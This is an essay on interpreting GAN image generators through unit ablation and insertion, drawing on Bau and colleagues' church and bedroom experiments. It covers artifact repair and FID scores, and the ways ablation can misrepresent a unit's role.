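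The tree experiment is the strongest evidence of causal contribution, because the two versions of each picture differ only in what happens to the 20 units. The labels help rule out an alternative explanation, that these units have the same value everywhere and the later layers malfunction without them. A unit with a high IoU for trees is more active where trees appear than elsewhere, so setting it to zero removes a difference that exists in the unaltered generator. The labels don't show how close zero is to the unit's normal value in places without trees.

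This evidence is about the 20 units as a group. Some of them may have been included because they matched trees well, even though they contribute nothing to generating them, and we can't tell which from the total effect. The group may also contribute to things other than trees.

Switching off 20 units made the chairs in conference rooms smaller and sparser but did not remove them. Those units therefore probably contribute to the chairs, even though the generator can draw chairs without them.

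## What do forced doors and uncovered walls show about the generator's organisation?

In the church generator, forcing twenty layer4 units linked to doors to the same values adds a door to a building but almost never to a tree or the sky. The response to a fixed signal therefore depends on what surrounds it, which makes the units less convenient for editing but better evidence about how the generator works.

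### The same signal, different doors

In 2018, Bau and colleagues took the 20 door units their search had found and forced them on at one position of the 8 by 8 grid at a time. This produced a different door on each of five buildings, and each door matched its building in orientation, size, material and style. In their example, a big stone wall gets a heavy door facing left, while a small hut gets a curtain door facing right.

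In 2020, Bau and colleagues repeated the test at every position in 10,000 random pictures, for a total of 640,000 insertions, and used the segmentation network to count the new door pixels. Doors were easy to add to buildings, especially on top of an existing window, and nearly impossible to add to trees or sky.

The 2018 experiment activated 20 units found by the search, setting them to their average value for doors, while the 2020 experiment activated the 20 units with the highest IoU for doors, setting them to their 1% threshold value. The two sets of units may therefore differ. Both experiments found the same pattern, so it probably doesn't depend on one particular choice of units or values. But each experiment used only one value per unit, so we don't know whether a much stronger signal would put a door in the sky.

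The forced values are identical in every case, so they can't determine what the door looks like. Its size and style must come from the rest of the layer, meaning the other 492 units at that position and all the units at the other 63. If the door units triggered a stored picture of a door, the doors would look alike. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the generator composes scenes from parts it can vary separately.

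The insertion results, however, pose a problem for the 2018 definition of explicit representation, which requires the door's appearance to be insensitive to the other units. The door's appearance depends heavily on those units, at least when an experimenter forces the door units on in places where they would normally be inactive.

The count of door pixels has two weaknesses. Bau and colleagues point out that some of the new pixels come from enlarging an existing door. The segmentation network also learned from photographs, where doors are in walls, so it might miss a door-shaped patch among clouds. The second weakness can't explain the whole result, because the published pictures show no door where the units were forced on in a tree.

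### Is there a veto?

Bau and colleagues wrote in 2018 that later layers can veto a door that doesn't suit its surroundings. In 2020, they described a learned structure that prevents the generator from drawing a door in the sky, and Bau's thesis calls it a "computational rule". These descriptions suggest that something actively suppresses the door. But the later layers might need more than the door units to draw a door, such as signals for a wall. The sky wouldn't supply those signals, so no door would appear even if nothing suppressed it.

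In the 2018 search, Bau and colleagues tried adding doors only at positions where forcing all 512 units would produce one. This filter implies that forcing all the units sometimes fails. Where it fails, the position has everything that a typical door position has, so the obstacle must come from neighbouring positions. A lack of wall signals at the chosen position therefore doesn't fully explain the failure, although a lack of wall around it could.

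One could test whether sky units suppress a door or a door needs a wall around it by forcing the door units on in the sky and then changing the surroundings. If ablating the nearby sky units is enough to make a door appear, those units were suppressing it. If a door appears only after wall units are forced on nearby, it needed the wall.

It is also unclear how often misplaced door signals occur in the generator without intervention. The door units match doors, so the first part of the generator, h, already activates them mostly where doors belong. If h never activates them in the sky, training never directly rewarded or penalised what the later layers would do with such a signal. The absence of sky doors would then be a by-product of how those layers normally draw doors, and it would be misleading to call it a rule against them. Counting how often the door units are jointly active in the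 sky in unaltered pictures without producing a door would show whether the later layers regularly correct such mistakes.

### Following the door through later layers

In the supplement to the 2018 paper, Bau and colleagues also traced what happens between layer4 and the picture. They forced the door units on at a sample of single positions and measured how much each later layer changed compared with the unaltered run. They divided each unit's change by that unit's average magnitude, so that units with large values would not dominate, and averaged the results over the layer. The change grew through the later layers and peaked at layer12. At layer14, it was larger when the position was near a building than when it was near trees or sky.

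The comparison at layer14 adds little to what the pictures show. The only step after layer14 converts it to colours, so any door in the picture must already have changed layer14. The comparison is useful mainly because it doesn't use the segmentation network, so the difference between buildings and sky is unlikely to be a labelling error.

The growth up to layer12 is more informative. The forced values are the same everywhere, so we already knew from the experiment's design that the later layers determine whether a door appears. Layer4 already contains information about the surroundings, in the values that nobody altered. The tracing suggests that the later layers combine this information with the forced values over several steps, and that the effect of the insertion builds up along the way.

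Bau and colleagues plotted insertions that visibly changed the picture separately from those that did not. The layer where the two curves separate would be a natural place to look for whatever keeps the door from appearing, but their discussion of the plot mentions only how the change grows and peaks. The experiment also lacks a comparison with 20 random units. A small change to almost any units might grow in the same way as it passes through the network, and then the peak at layer12 would not be evidence of anything specific to doors. Even a clear separation between the curves would show only where the difference arises, not how the generator suppresses the signal, which Bau and colleagues ask but leave open.

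### Looking for rules in the weights

A network's weights determine how it combines signals, so they are a better place to look for a rule than the activity in a single picture. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, treat each layer as a memory that associates contexts with things to draw. In the simplest version, the layer's weights W turn the features k at one location into a pattern of output features v:

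v = Wk.

To change one association, they add a matrix Λdᵀ to W, where d is a direction in the space of input features and Λ sets the change in the output. The new output is

(W + Λdᵀ)k = Wk + Λ(dᵀk).

The number dᵀk measures how strongly the context d is present in k. The edit does not change the output where this number is zero. It can therefore change what the layer does in one kind of context, such as the top of a tower, with little effect elsewhere.

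They applied this kind of edit to the relationship between windows and reflected light. As Bau describes it, they generated 15 images with and without windows by switching window units on and off, and a person marked areas far from the windows where the reflected light differed. They then searched each layer for a change along a single direction that would reverse the relationship, making those areas dark when there was a window and bright when there was none. Layer 6 gave the best result.

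This comes closer to a mechanism than the door insertions do, because it identifies a specific change to the weights that alters how one part of a scene affects another. But it doesn't show that the unaltered generator computes reflections in layer 6. A change there might reverse the relationship by compensating for what other layers do, much as Hase and colleagues could edit facts in a language model at layers other than those that seemed to store them. Bau and colleagues did not use the method to investigate why doors don't appear in the sky. A similar search could look for the smallest change to the weights that allows doors in the sky without changing ordinary churches.

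### Walls where the trees were

Plausible walls and windows appeared where the removed trees had been. Bau and colleagues infer that the generator computes more of the scene than the finished picture needs and has learned a model of the scene that goes beyond the visible pixels. In his thesis, Bau gives more prominence to a weaker conclusion, that the generator processes trees and buildings as separate objects. He moves the claim about hidden parts of the scene to a footnote, where he says the generator has "apparently" learned to model them.

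The stronger claim would be surprising if true, because the discriminator only receives finished pictures. Training therefore doesn't directly reward the generator for representing what is behind a tree. The generator might still do this if the easiest way to draw a church with a tree in front is to lay out the whole building and then cover part of it.

Alternatively, the later layers may fill the gap only after the tree signal is gone. They have learned to produce coherent pictures, so if there is wall on both sides of a position, they are likely to continue the wall across it. The generator need not have already encoded any particular window behind the tree.

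Ablation adds nothing to layer4, so the later layers must compute the new wall from values that were already there. Under both explanations, then, the unaltered layer4 contains enough information to determine the wall. The explanations differ on whether that information is at the covered position or around it, and on how much of the wall the later layers compute when the tree is present.

### How to tell whether the wall was already there

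To settle this, one could train a simple classifier on visible parts of buildings to tell from a layer's activity whether a position shows a window or a blank wall. Before switching off any neurons, one would apply it to positions that a tree completely covers, then compare its predictions with what appears there after ablation.

Windows often come in rows, so the classifier might be able to guess the hidden ones from the visible part of the building alone. It would therefore have to beat a second classifier that uses only the neighbouring positions. If it did so at layer4, the generator would represent at least the rough layout of the hidden wall. If it still did so several layers later, the generator would also be working out the wall's details. If it never beat the second classifier, filling in would be the better explanation.

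As it stands, network dissection can't show whether the generator represents hidden windows, because it compares a unit's activity only with visible objects. Suppose a window unit is active where the image shows a tree, because the generator represents a window behind it. The segmentation network labels those pixels "tree", so the unit's activity counts as a mismatch and lowers its IoU for windows. Some of these apparent errors could therefore be evidence of hidden windows. A simple first test would be to check whether they predict where windows appear once the trees are removed.

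Bau's thesis contains some indirect evidence that the information is local. Bau cut small patches out of a generator's featuremaps and rendered them without their neighbours. In Progressive GANs, from layer4 onwards, a patch usually produced the same object alone as it did in the full picture. If later layers mostly draw a position from its own values, the uncovered wall probably comes from values at that position too. But these patches still had the signals for their visible objects. Neighbours might matter much more once the tree signal is gone, and the door experiment suggests that they sometimes do. An easy test would be to cut out a patch with a tree in front of a building, switch off the tree units and render the patch alone. If it showed a wall with windows, it would be hard to argue that the generator had filled in the wall from neighbouring positions.

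The weight edits give mixed evidence about the generator's organisation. In StyleGAN2, a later GAN, an edit from the thesis removes trees in front of buildings, but the generator can still draw trees next to them. The edited layer's input must therefore differ between the two kinds of tree, so it seems to carry some information about the building behind, perhaps only that there is one. Another edit removes glasses from faces and recovers most of the face, but the distortion from the lenses remains. If the generator had prepared an ordinary face and then added glasses on top, we would expect the distortion to disappear with them.

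Some generators are designed to represent parts of a scene that are hidden behind objects. *Compositional Transformers for Scene Generation* (2021) describes GANformer2, which builds the layout of a scene by laying segments on top of each other, for example a road first and then a car. Removing the car reveals the road because the road is already in the layout. GANformer2 can even produce empty scenes after training on pictures that all contain at least three objects. This suggests that when Bau and colleagues could not remove chairs from conference rooms, the generator's design mattered as well as how often chairs appear in the training pictures. A Progressive GAN has no separate segments to remove, so the claim that it represents walls behind objects needs separate evidence.

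*pix2gestalt* (2024) raises a similar possibility for diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise in many steps. It hypothesizes that these models have implicitly learned to represent whole objects, including the covered parts. The method then trains a model on partly covered objects paired with complete ones, so good results would not show how much the original model already represented.

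### Behaviour at layer4 and the steps behind it

The door insertions and the uncovered walls show how the later layers respond when someone changes their input at layer4. These responses can support conclusions about organisation, for instance that whether there is a door and what it looks like depend on partly different values. But someone could know the response to every possible change at layer4 without knowing any step of the computation that produces it. The tracing experiment and the edit to reflected light concern those steps, but the tracing experiment measures only the size of a change, and the edit shows only that one alteration to the weights is enough to reverse an effect.

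In an ordinary church picture, the door may end up in a wall mainly because h activates the door units there, but none of these experiments examines where h activates them.

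## Does removing the units behind faulty images explain the faults?

Progressive GANs often generate visibly defective pictures. In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues sorted generated pictures by hand and found defects, or artifacts, in about 17% of churches, 39% of faces and 41% of bedrooms. Some churches were transparent, and some bedrooms had no bed. In 2018, Bau and colleagues had already looked for the units associated with such defects and removed them. Removing these units may be their most useful edit, but it explains the least about the generator.

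For each of the 512 units of layer4, a person looked at the ten pictures, out of 1,000, in which the unit was most active, and marked the unit if those pictures had noticeable defects. The person found 20 such units in about ten minutes, and Bau and colleagues set all 20 to zero.

### Measuring the repair

They measured the result with the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, a standard measure of how far a set of generated pictures is from a set of real ones. An image classifier called Inception-v3 first turns every picture into a list of features. FID then compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in the two sets:

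FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. With only one feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real pictures have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones have 1 and 1, the FID is 4 + 1 = 5. Lower is better, and two sets with the same statistics score 0.

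Ablating the 20 units lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, whereas ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. Paid raters also compared altered pictures with the originals. They found the repaired picture more realistic 72.4% of the time, against 49.9% for random units, which is about what guessing would give. (In their extended abstract of January 2019, Bau and colleagues print different figures, 52.87 falling to 32.11 and a preference of 79.0%, but the pattern is the same.)

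For the FID scores, Bau and colleagues chose 10,000 generated pictures in which the 20 units were highly active, which is where removing them should help most. The scores therefore don't show how much removing the units improves the generator's average picture. Bau and colleagues claim that the altered network beats the state of the art, but supporting this claim would require a comparison on ordinary samples.

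Choosing pictures this way can also skew their content. If one of the units is active mostly on towers, the sample will have too many towers, and its FID will be high even if every tower looks fine. Removing the unit could then lower the FID by making towers rarer, without repairing any faults. The raters' preference is better evidence of repair, because they compared two versions of the same picture.

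FID also misses some differences in shape. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) compare two cat generators that both have an FID of 8.53, although one produces cat-shaped objects more often. They suggest that the classifier behind FID relies more on texture than people do.

### What the random units rule out

Removing random units as a control rules out the possibility that removing any 20 units makes pictures look better, perhaps by simplifying them. That effect can occur, as Choi, Chang and Choi (2022) found with faulty faces from StyleGAN2 in *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?* They use "neuron" to mean one unit at one position. In the earliest layer, zeroing a random 30% of the active neurons lowered the FID from 48.9 to 43.5, while zeroing the neurons they suspected of causing faults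 lowered it only to 44.9. In layer 3, zeroing the suspected neurons lowered it to 31.9, while zeroing random ones raised it to 55.4.

However, Bau and colleagues' control is weaker than it looks. They selected pictures in which the artifact units are highly active, so 20 random units will usually be less active there, and setting them to zero will change the pictures less. A stricter control would remove 20 units that are just as active in those pictures but that nobody marked as faulty. Choi and colleagues come closer to this because they draw their random neurons from the active ones.

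Bau and colleagues test whether units cause something by both ablating them (turning them off) and forcing them on. For the 20 artifact units, they report only ablation. To complete the test, they would need to force those units on in good pictures and look for defects.

### Finding the units automatically

To avoid having a person pick the units, Bau and colleagues computed an FID for each one. They generated 200,000 pictures, took the 10,000 in which the unit was most active, and compared these with real photographs. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, 10 were also among the 20 picked by hand. Two random sets of 20 units would share fewer than one on average (20 × 20/512 ≈ 0.8), so the score is informative, but half of the hand-picked units were not among the 20 worst. Some units with bad scores are also harmless. In a church generator, Tousi and colleagues found a unit with the fifth-worst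 score out of 512 whose pictures look natural.

Their own method is close to network dissection with "defect" as the concept. They labelled 2,000 pictures as normal or faulty and trained a classifier on them. A heatmap of the regions that most influenced the classifier then served as a rough outline of each defect, and they ranked units by IoU with these outlines. They tried two repairs. One ablates the highest-ranked units in layer 6. The other goes through the early layers in order and multiplies the activity of the highest-ranked units in each by 0.9(1 − s), where s is the unit's defect score on a scale from 0 to 1. Their FID scores for 1,000 faulty pictures of each kind were as follows:

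| | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units with the worst FID | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units that match defects | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Weakening units layer by layer | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal pictures, for comparison | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

On faces, Bau and colleagues' automatic method did worse than no repair and even worse than choosing units at random. Weakening units layer by layer did best everywhere, and for churches it nearly reached the FID of normal pictures. Yet people judged only 54.5% of 500 repaired churches to be normal. Evidently, a set of pictures can have almost the right statistics while nearly half of them are still faulty. Some repairs also removed things that were not defects, such as a person's glasses.

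Newer repair methods can work without targeting internal units. *DIAMOND* (2026) works on flow-matching models, which are related to diffusion models. A separate detector estimates how likely each pixel is to belong to a defect, and the method uses these estimates to steer the picture away from defects during generation. Such a method can succeed even if nobody knows how the model produces the defects.

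### What do the artifact units do?

An engineer now knows which pictures are likely to fail and which units to silence. This gives the engineer real control over the faults and is fair evidence that the units help cause them, at least in pictures where the units are highly active. But we still don't know what the units compute. "Artifact" is a category of things people dislike in pictures, and there is no reason to expect a generator to produce stains, transparent walls and bad textures in the same way. Tousi and colleagues found separate groups of units in layer 6 associated with separate kinds of fault. When the automatic methods failed to remove a texture fault from a picture of a church, ablating 15 units chosen by hand for that fault removed it.

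Removing the units linked to a problem can also leave most of the problem in place. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a classifier of skin lesions that wrongly relied on red skin, plasters and rulers in the photographs. Removing 40 of the 512 neurons in its penultimate layer, all linked to such features, made it slightly more accurate on clean photographs. But adding red colour still lowered its accuracy on harmless lesions by over 20%, and only retraining made it much less sensitive.

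It is also unclear whether the artifact units cause the faults or pass them on. Three convolutional layers come before layer4, and a fault could start in any of them. Ablating the units at layer4 would remove the fault either way.

Choi and colleagues studied StyleGAN2 neurons that are rarely active, meaning above zero in at most 30% of pictures. In one face with a strange object on the chin, many of these neurons were active at the chin in layer 5. When the researchers zeroed the rarely active neurons in layers 0, 1 and 3, both the layer 5 activity at the chin and the object disappeared. In that picture, the layer 5 activity depended on a fault that had started earlier, though someone who examined only layer 5 might have called its neurons the cause.

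Across 1,300 faulty faces, zeroing rare neurons in those three early layers lowered the FID from 48.9 to 29.6, while zeroing random active neurons in the same layers raised it to 178.0. Tousi and colleagues' success with several layers also fits the idea that some faults begin early, but their method changes more units than an ablation in one layer does, which could also explain its success.

### Why would training leave them there?

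Choi and colleagues suggest that rare neurons help to produce unusual content and that artifacts appear when this fails. From 50,000 church images generated by a Progressive GAN, they compared the 2,000 in which the most rare neurons were active with the 2,000 in which the fewest were. The first group was less realistic but more varied. Its precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, was 0.42, compared with 0.90 for the second group. Its recall, the share of real images that the generated ones cover, was 0.36, compared with 0.19.

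If this is right, the repair works partly by making pictures more ordinary, which could explain the missing glasses. But the comparison shows only a correlation. An unusual latent vector might both activate rare neurons and produce a bad picture.

Jeong, Han and Choi (2021), in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, look at how training might produce such neurons. They noticed that neurons in defective regions are often active only in a small region of the space of latent vectors. To measure this, they start from a vector z and move each of its numbers up and down, one at a time, until the neuron's activity reaches zero or the search reaches a limit. They then calculate how sharply the activity curves. If a neuron has the value 6 at z and falls to zero after 2 steps in either direction, its slopes are −3 on the right and 3 on the left, and the curvature is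 (−3 − 3)/(2 + 2) = −1.5. If it takes 10 steps each way, the curvature is −0.06.

Their argument about training approximates the discriminator's score y for one picture as a sum over the neurons in a layer of the generator:

y = Σ aᵢhᵢ,

where hᵢ is a neuron's activity and aᵢ is how much the score changes with it. A neuron makes the picture look less real to the discriminator if aᵢhᵢ is negative. A training step that raises y changes the neuron's activity to

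hᵢ + c·aᵢ‖p‖²,

where p is the activity of the previous layer and c is a small positive number. When aᵢhᵢ is negative, the added term has the opposite sign from hᵢ, so the activity moves towards zero. If the same neuron hurts many pictures, training should keep shrinking the region in which it is active. An artifact neuron would be one whose region never quite disappeared. In their 2019 paper, Karras and colleagues independently proposed something similar, that training squeezes bad pictures into small parts of the latent space.

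Unlike the repairs, this account attempts to explain why the faults exist. But it describes single training steps in a simplified network, and Jeong and colleagues themselves call the theoretical reasons an open question. It also doesn't explain why training stops before the region is gone. One possible reason is that the discriminator can't detect the faults. Tousi and colleagues found that its scores barely separate faulty faces from normal ones.

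Repairs based on this idea had mixed results. Jeong and colleagues weakened the 100 units with the most sharply curved activity and measured realism with a score that compares each picture with real photographs. The score rose for five of the seven generators but fell for the Progressive GANs that make churches (from 1.012 to 1.000) and bedrooms (1.017 to 1.002). So the most developed explanation did not lead to better repairs of these scenes, although a poor repair doesn't refute the explanation.

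### Faults with a known cause

Sometimes a fault is easy to trace to the training data. A StyleGAN2 church generator sometimes writes text across its pictures, and Bau and colleagues note that the text resembles the watermarks on stock photographs in the training set. The generator presumably learned the watermarks the same way it learned doors. In 1,000 unaltered pictures, 64 had a watermark in the middle and 26 had one at the bottom. Zeroing the 30 units that best matched the text removed all the middle ones but left 6 at the bottom. Zeroing 60 left 4 and began to distort the churches. A small change to the weights of one layer removed all the watermarks. We didn't need any of these repairs to explain why the text appears, and we learn little about its cause from how well each one worked.

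The best explanation of a fault comes from the original StyleGAN, whose pictures often contain blobs that look like water droplets. Karras and colleagues traced them to a step that rescales every featuremap by its own standard deviation, which erases information about how strong the featuremap is relative to others. A tall spike at one position gets around this. Suppose a 64 by 64 featuremap has a standard deviation of 1, and one of its 4,096 positions gets a spike of 640. The standard deviation rises to about 10, so the rescaling shrinks everything else to a tenth. The height of the spike thus controls the strength of the rest of the featuremap. (*Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021) likewise blames an architecture that promotes very large activity in some places.)

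If this account is right, the droplets should vanish when the network no longer rescales its featuremaps this way, and they did when Karras and colleagues removed that step and retrained the network. The account also explains what the droplets are for, which their appearance doesn't reveal. The droplet fails to form in perhaps one picture in a thousand, and that picture is severely corrupted. Someone looking for visible defects would have marked the droplet for removal, but ablating it would probably have ruined otherwise good pictures.

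## When does ablation give the wrong picture of a unit's role?

StyleGAN's droplet sets the strength of a feature map. Zeroing it would ruin good pictures, which could lead someone to conclude wrongly that the droplet held whatever had gone missing. Ablation can lead to several mistakes of this kind, and they are easiest to see in formulas small enough to understand completely.

### A constant that the tree depends on

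Let y be the amount of tree at one position in a picture, with

y = max(0, t + u − 2).

Here t is 1 where there is a tree and 0 elsewhere, and u is always 2. Where there is a tree, y = max(0, 1 + 2 − 2) = 1. Elsewhere, y = max(0, 0 + 2 − 2) = 0. Setting u to zero gives y = max(0, 1 + 0 − 2) = 0, so the tree disappears. But u has the same value in every picture, so it carries no information about trees.

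Researchers commonly ablate a unit in one of three ways. Zero ablation sets it to 0, mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, and resampled ablation sets it to its value on another, randomly chosen input. For u, the average and the resampled value are both 2, so mean and resampled ablation change nothing. Only zero ablation deletes the tree, because it gives u an off-distribution value, meaning one that the network never produces by itself. Training adjusts the later layers to values that occur, so their response to any other value is largely accidental.

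Mean ablation isn't always safer. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that setting units to their mean did significantly more damage to classifiers of small photographs than setting them to zero. One likely reason is that many units are at zero most of the time. Suppose a tree unit is 10 on trees and 0 elsewhere, and trees fill a fifth of all positions. Its mean is 2, a value it never takes, so mean ablation would put a faint tree signal everywhere, even in the sky.

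The GAN experiments used zero ablation. A truly constant unit would not have earned the label "tree", so u itself is no threat to them. But IoU depends only on whether a unit is above its threshold, so a unit that is 6 on trees and 5 elsewhere could match trees perfectly. Suppose that

y = max(0, v + u − 5),

where u is this unit and v, the contribution of other units, is 9 on trees and 0 elsewhere. The normal amount of tree is 9 + 6 − 5 = 10. Giving u its treeless value of 5 lowers this to 9, a drop of 10%. Setting u to zero lowers it to 4, a drop of 60%. The larger figure mostly measures how much the later layers rely on u being around 5, which has nothing to do with trees.

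Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves a general version of this for an idealised network whose components add their contributions. Deleting a component changes the output in proportion to the component's absolute level (6 in the example), while swapping in its value from a matched input changes it in proportion to the difference between the two values (1 in the example). The size of one change does not limit the size of the other.

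### How large a change is zero?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation is a Dose*, turn this into a scale. They work with pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it. If a unit has the value a on one input and a′ on its partner, let m be the midpoint of the two values and Δ = a′ − a. Replacing a with v then gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

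A dose of +1 leaves the unit's value unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its original value and its partner's, and −1 sets it to the partner's value. Doses below −1 push it past the partner's value.

The same scale works for a picture with a tree and a matching picture without one. If a unit is 6 with the tree and 0 without it, setting it to zero is a dose of −1, which is what removing the tree signal should mean. If it is 6 and 2, zero is a dose of −2. If it is 6 and 5, as in the last example, zero is a dose of −11. For the constant u of the first formula, Δ is 0 and there is no dose, because no value of u marks the absence of a tree.

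Mean and resampled ablation have a similar problem. Ahmad and colleagues point out that the mean is roughly neutral on average but gives a large dose to pairs whose two values are close together, and that a resampled value depends on the other input it comes from. In all three methods, the dose depends on the data and differs from pair to pair.

Nobody has reported the doses for the tree units. Bau and colleagues found that the pictures still looked realistic after ablation, which is some evidence that it did not push the later layers far from their usual inputs. This isn't conclusive, because zeroing the constant in the first formula also produces an ordinary picture without a tree.

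It would be better to repeat the tree experiment using values from places without trees instead of zeros. All 20 values should come from the same place in the same picture, since values from 20 different pictures could form a combination that never occurs. If the loss of tree pixels stayed near 53.3%, the choice of zero would not matter much. If it fell to 10%, most of the published effect would be due to using zeros. The test would still combine values from one picture with the rest of another, so it would reduce off-distribution activity but not eliminate it.

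### Two units with the same job

Now suppose that

y = max(a, b),

where a and b are both 1 on trees and 0 elsewhere. Removing a leaves max(0, 1) = 1, and removing b leaves max(1, 0) = 1. Removing both leaves 0. Someone who tested units one at a time would conclude that neither has anything to do with trees, although together they are the only source of trees.

This kind of redundancy is common in classifiers. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some units matter for most classes, some for particular classes, and some for none. It also reports that the network tolerates damage partly because different units represent the same features.

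Redundancy affects the GAN experiments less than single-unit tests because they remove units in groups of 20. The search that Bau and colleagues used in 2018 also handles redundancy better than ranking units by their individual effects would. Suppose it starts with a fully ablated and b half ablated, because a has the higher IoU. Then y = max(0, 0.5) = 0.5, and ablating b further removes more of the tree, so the search raises b's weight too. But it keeps only 20 units at the end. If 65 units could each draw a sofa alone, removing 20 of them would have no effect. The tree units are less redundant than that, since the trees thin out gradually as more units are removed, but redundancy could account for part of the 46.7% of tree pixels that remained.

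### Do later layers repair the damage?

In y = max(a, b), b is 1 both before and after a is ablated, and the tree survives because b was sufficient all along. In language models, other components seem to respond to an ablation. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated an attention layer, later layers changed their behaviour and partly made up for the loss. They named this the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda later studied such self-repair systematically and concluded that it is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

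Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this repair is an illusion. Suppose one component contributes 10 to the output, and a later component always subtracts 40% of that contribution. The normal output is 10 − 4 = 6. After the first component is ablated, the output is 0 − 0 = 0. The later component has followed the same rule throughout, but it appears to compensate for the loss because its contribution has risen from −4 to 0. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

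They tested this on four language models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They varied the dose to these neurons and measured how the contribution E of each later component changed. (Their components are fixed directions in the model's activity, some of them single neurons.) Between doses of +1 and −1, the contribution was close to a straight line,

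E = own + γλ,

where "own" is what the component contributes at a dose of 0, and γ is negative for a counterweight. A backup that switched on only after damage would instead stay flat and then rise. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the responses at two others, with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

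This is good evidence against emergency backups in these cases, but it covers only one task, which has a one-word answer. The components were also chosen because their weights favour or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Other recent work describes real backups. Khemais cites a study by Gong and colleagues in which ablations activated dormant components in nine models and distorted other components' importance scores.

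In the example, the first component directly contributes 10, but removing it changes the output by only 6. Ablation correctly measures how much the output depends on the component. It understates the component's role only if we want to know its direct contribution.

The same thing could happen in a GAN. Layers after layer4 might normally suppress trees to some degree. If that suppression weakened when the 20 tree units were removed, more of the tree would remain than the loss of those units would suggest. Progressive GANs also rescale the activity at each position to a fixed size between layers, so removing some units makes the others stronger. If all 512 units were equally active, removing 20 would strengthen the rest by only 2%. But if the 20 tree units accounted for half of the squared activity where a tree stands, the others would become 41% stronger.

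A dose experiment could look for both effects by moving the tree units from their normal values to treeless ones in several steps and recording, at each step, the later units that match trees. Bau and colleagues instead varied how many units they removed, setting each removed unit all the way to zero.

### A gate looks like a tree unit

The third formula is

y = g × t,

where t is 1 on trees and 0 elsewhere, and g is 1 in every outdoor scene. Removing t gives 1 × 0 = 0 and removing g gives 0 × 1 = 0. The two ablations look identical, although only t determines where the trees are. The effects also don't add up. Each unit seems responsible for the whole tree, so their separate effects sum to 2 for a tree of size 1. In the case of redundancy, the separate effects sum to 0. It would therefore be a mistake to ablate units one at a time and read the results as shares of the tree.

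Insertion can distinguish t from g. At an outdoor position with no tree, forcing t to 1 draws a tree, while forcing g to 1 changes nothing because it is already 1. Bau and colleagues require both ablation and insertion to call units a cause, which guards against mistaking a gate for a tree unit. In 2018, they showed that forcing tree units on in new places draws trees there. The group of 20 units as a whole is therefore not just a gate, though a few of its units could be. Bau and colleagues report no insertion test for the artifact units, so some of those might only amplify faults that other units create.

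Neuroscientists faced this problem before anyone ablated an artificial network. In *The Brain as an Engineering Problem* (1961), the psychologist Richard Gregory noted that removing a resistor from a radio can make it howl, but it would be absurd to conclude that the resistor's function is to suppress howling. The howl is what the rest of the circuit produces without the resistor. Similarly, when Bau and colleagues ablated window units in a network generating bedrooms, paintings sometimes appeared, but this doesn't show that the units' function is to suppress paintings.

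In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated an old processor whose workings engineers know completely. They ran three video games on it, including Donkey Kong, and removed its transistors one at a time. Some removals stopped only one game, because each transistor helps with a simple operation, such as adding two numbers, and the games differ in which operations they need. Calling a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" because its removal stopped only that game would therefore misdescribe what it does.

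Inferring a unit's function from the one thing that disappears can therefore be seriously misleading. The claim that the GAN's tree units produce trees is more credible than the claim that certain transistors are specific to Donkey Kong, for two reasons. Bau and colleagues chose the units because their activity matches trees, whereas Jonas and Kording selected transistors only by the effect of removing them. Inserting the tree units also adds trees, while nobody could start Donkey Kong by forcing one transistor on. However, Jonas and Kording tested only three games, a small sample of what a processor can do, and the published results report the loss of only one class of object, an even smaller sample of what a church generator can draw.

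### One unit for several concepts

In all three formulas, every unit has one job. A network could instead use a distributed code, in which each concept is a pattern across many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. It can even encode more concepts than it has units, which researchers call superposition. Suppose two units encode three objects like this:

| Object present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
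|---|---|---|
| Tree | 1 | 0 |
| Hedge | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Door | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The later layers compute how much of an object to draw by multiplying the two units' values by the numbers in that object's row, adding the results and setting negative totals to zero. When a tree is the only object, the tree row gives 1 and the other two rows give −0.5, so only the tree appears. The other objects work the same way when they are alone. When a tree and a hedge occur together, the two units' values are 0.5 and 0.87, and both objects are drawn at about half strength. Superposition therefore works best for things that rarely occur together.

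Setting unit 1 to zero removes trees completely and weakens hedges and doors by about a quarter. Setting unit 2 to zero leaves trees alone, but the later layers can no longer tell hedges from doors, because both rows give 0.25 for either object. Unit 1 is highest on trees and its ablation removes them, so it would pass for a tree unit. It would still be wrong to say that it only encodes trees. (Units in a Progressive GAN can go only slightly below zero, so a generator would need a different code, but units could share concepts in the same way.)

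Ablation could clearly mislead in the GAN experiments if one unit helps encode several things. Layer4 has 512 units to encode every object along with its position, colour and style, so some sharing would not be surprising. Counting other objects after ablation would be the obvious check, but those counts are missing.

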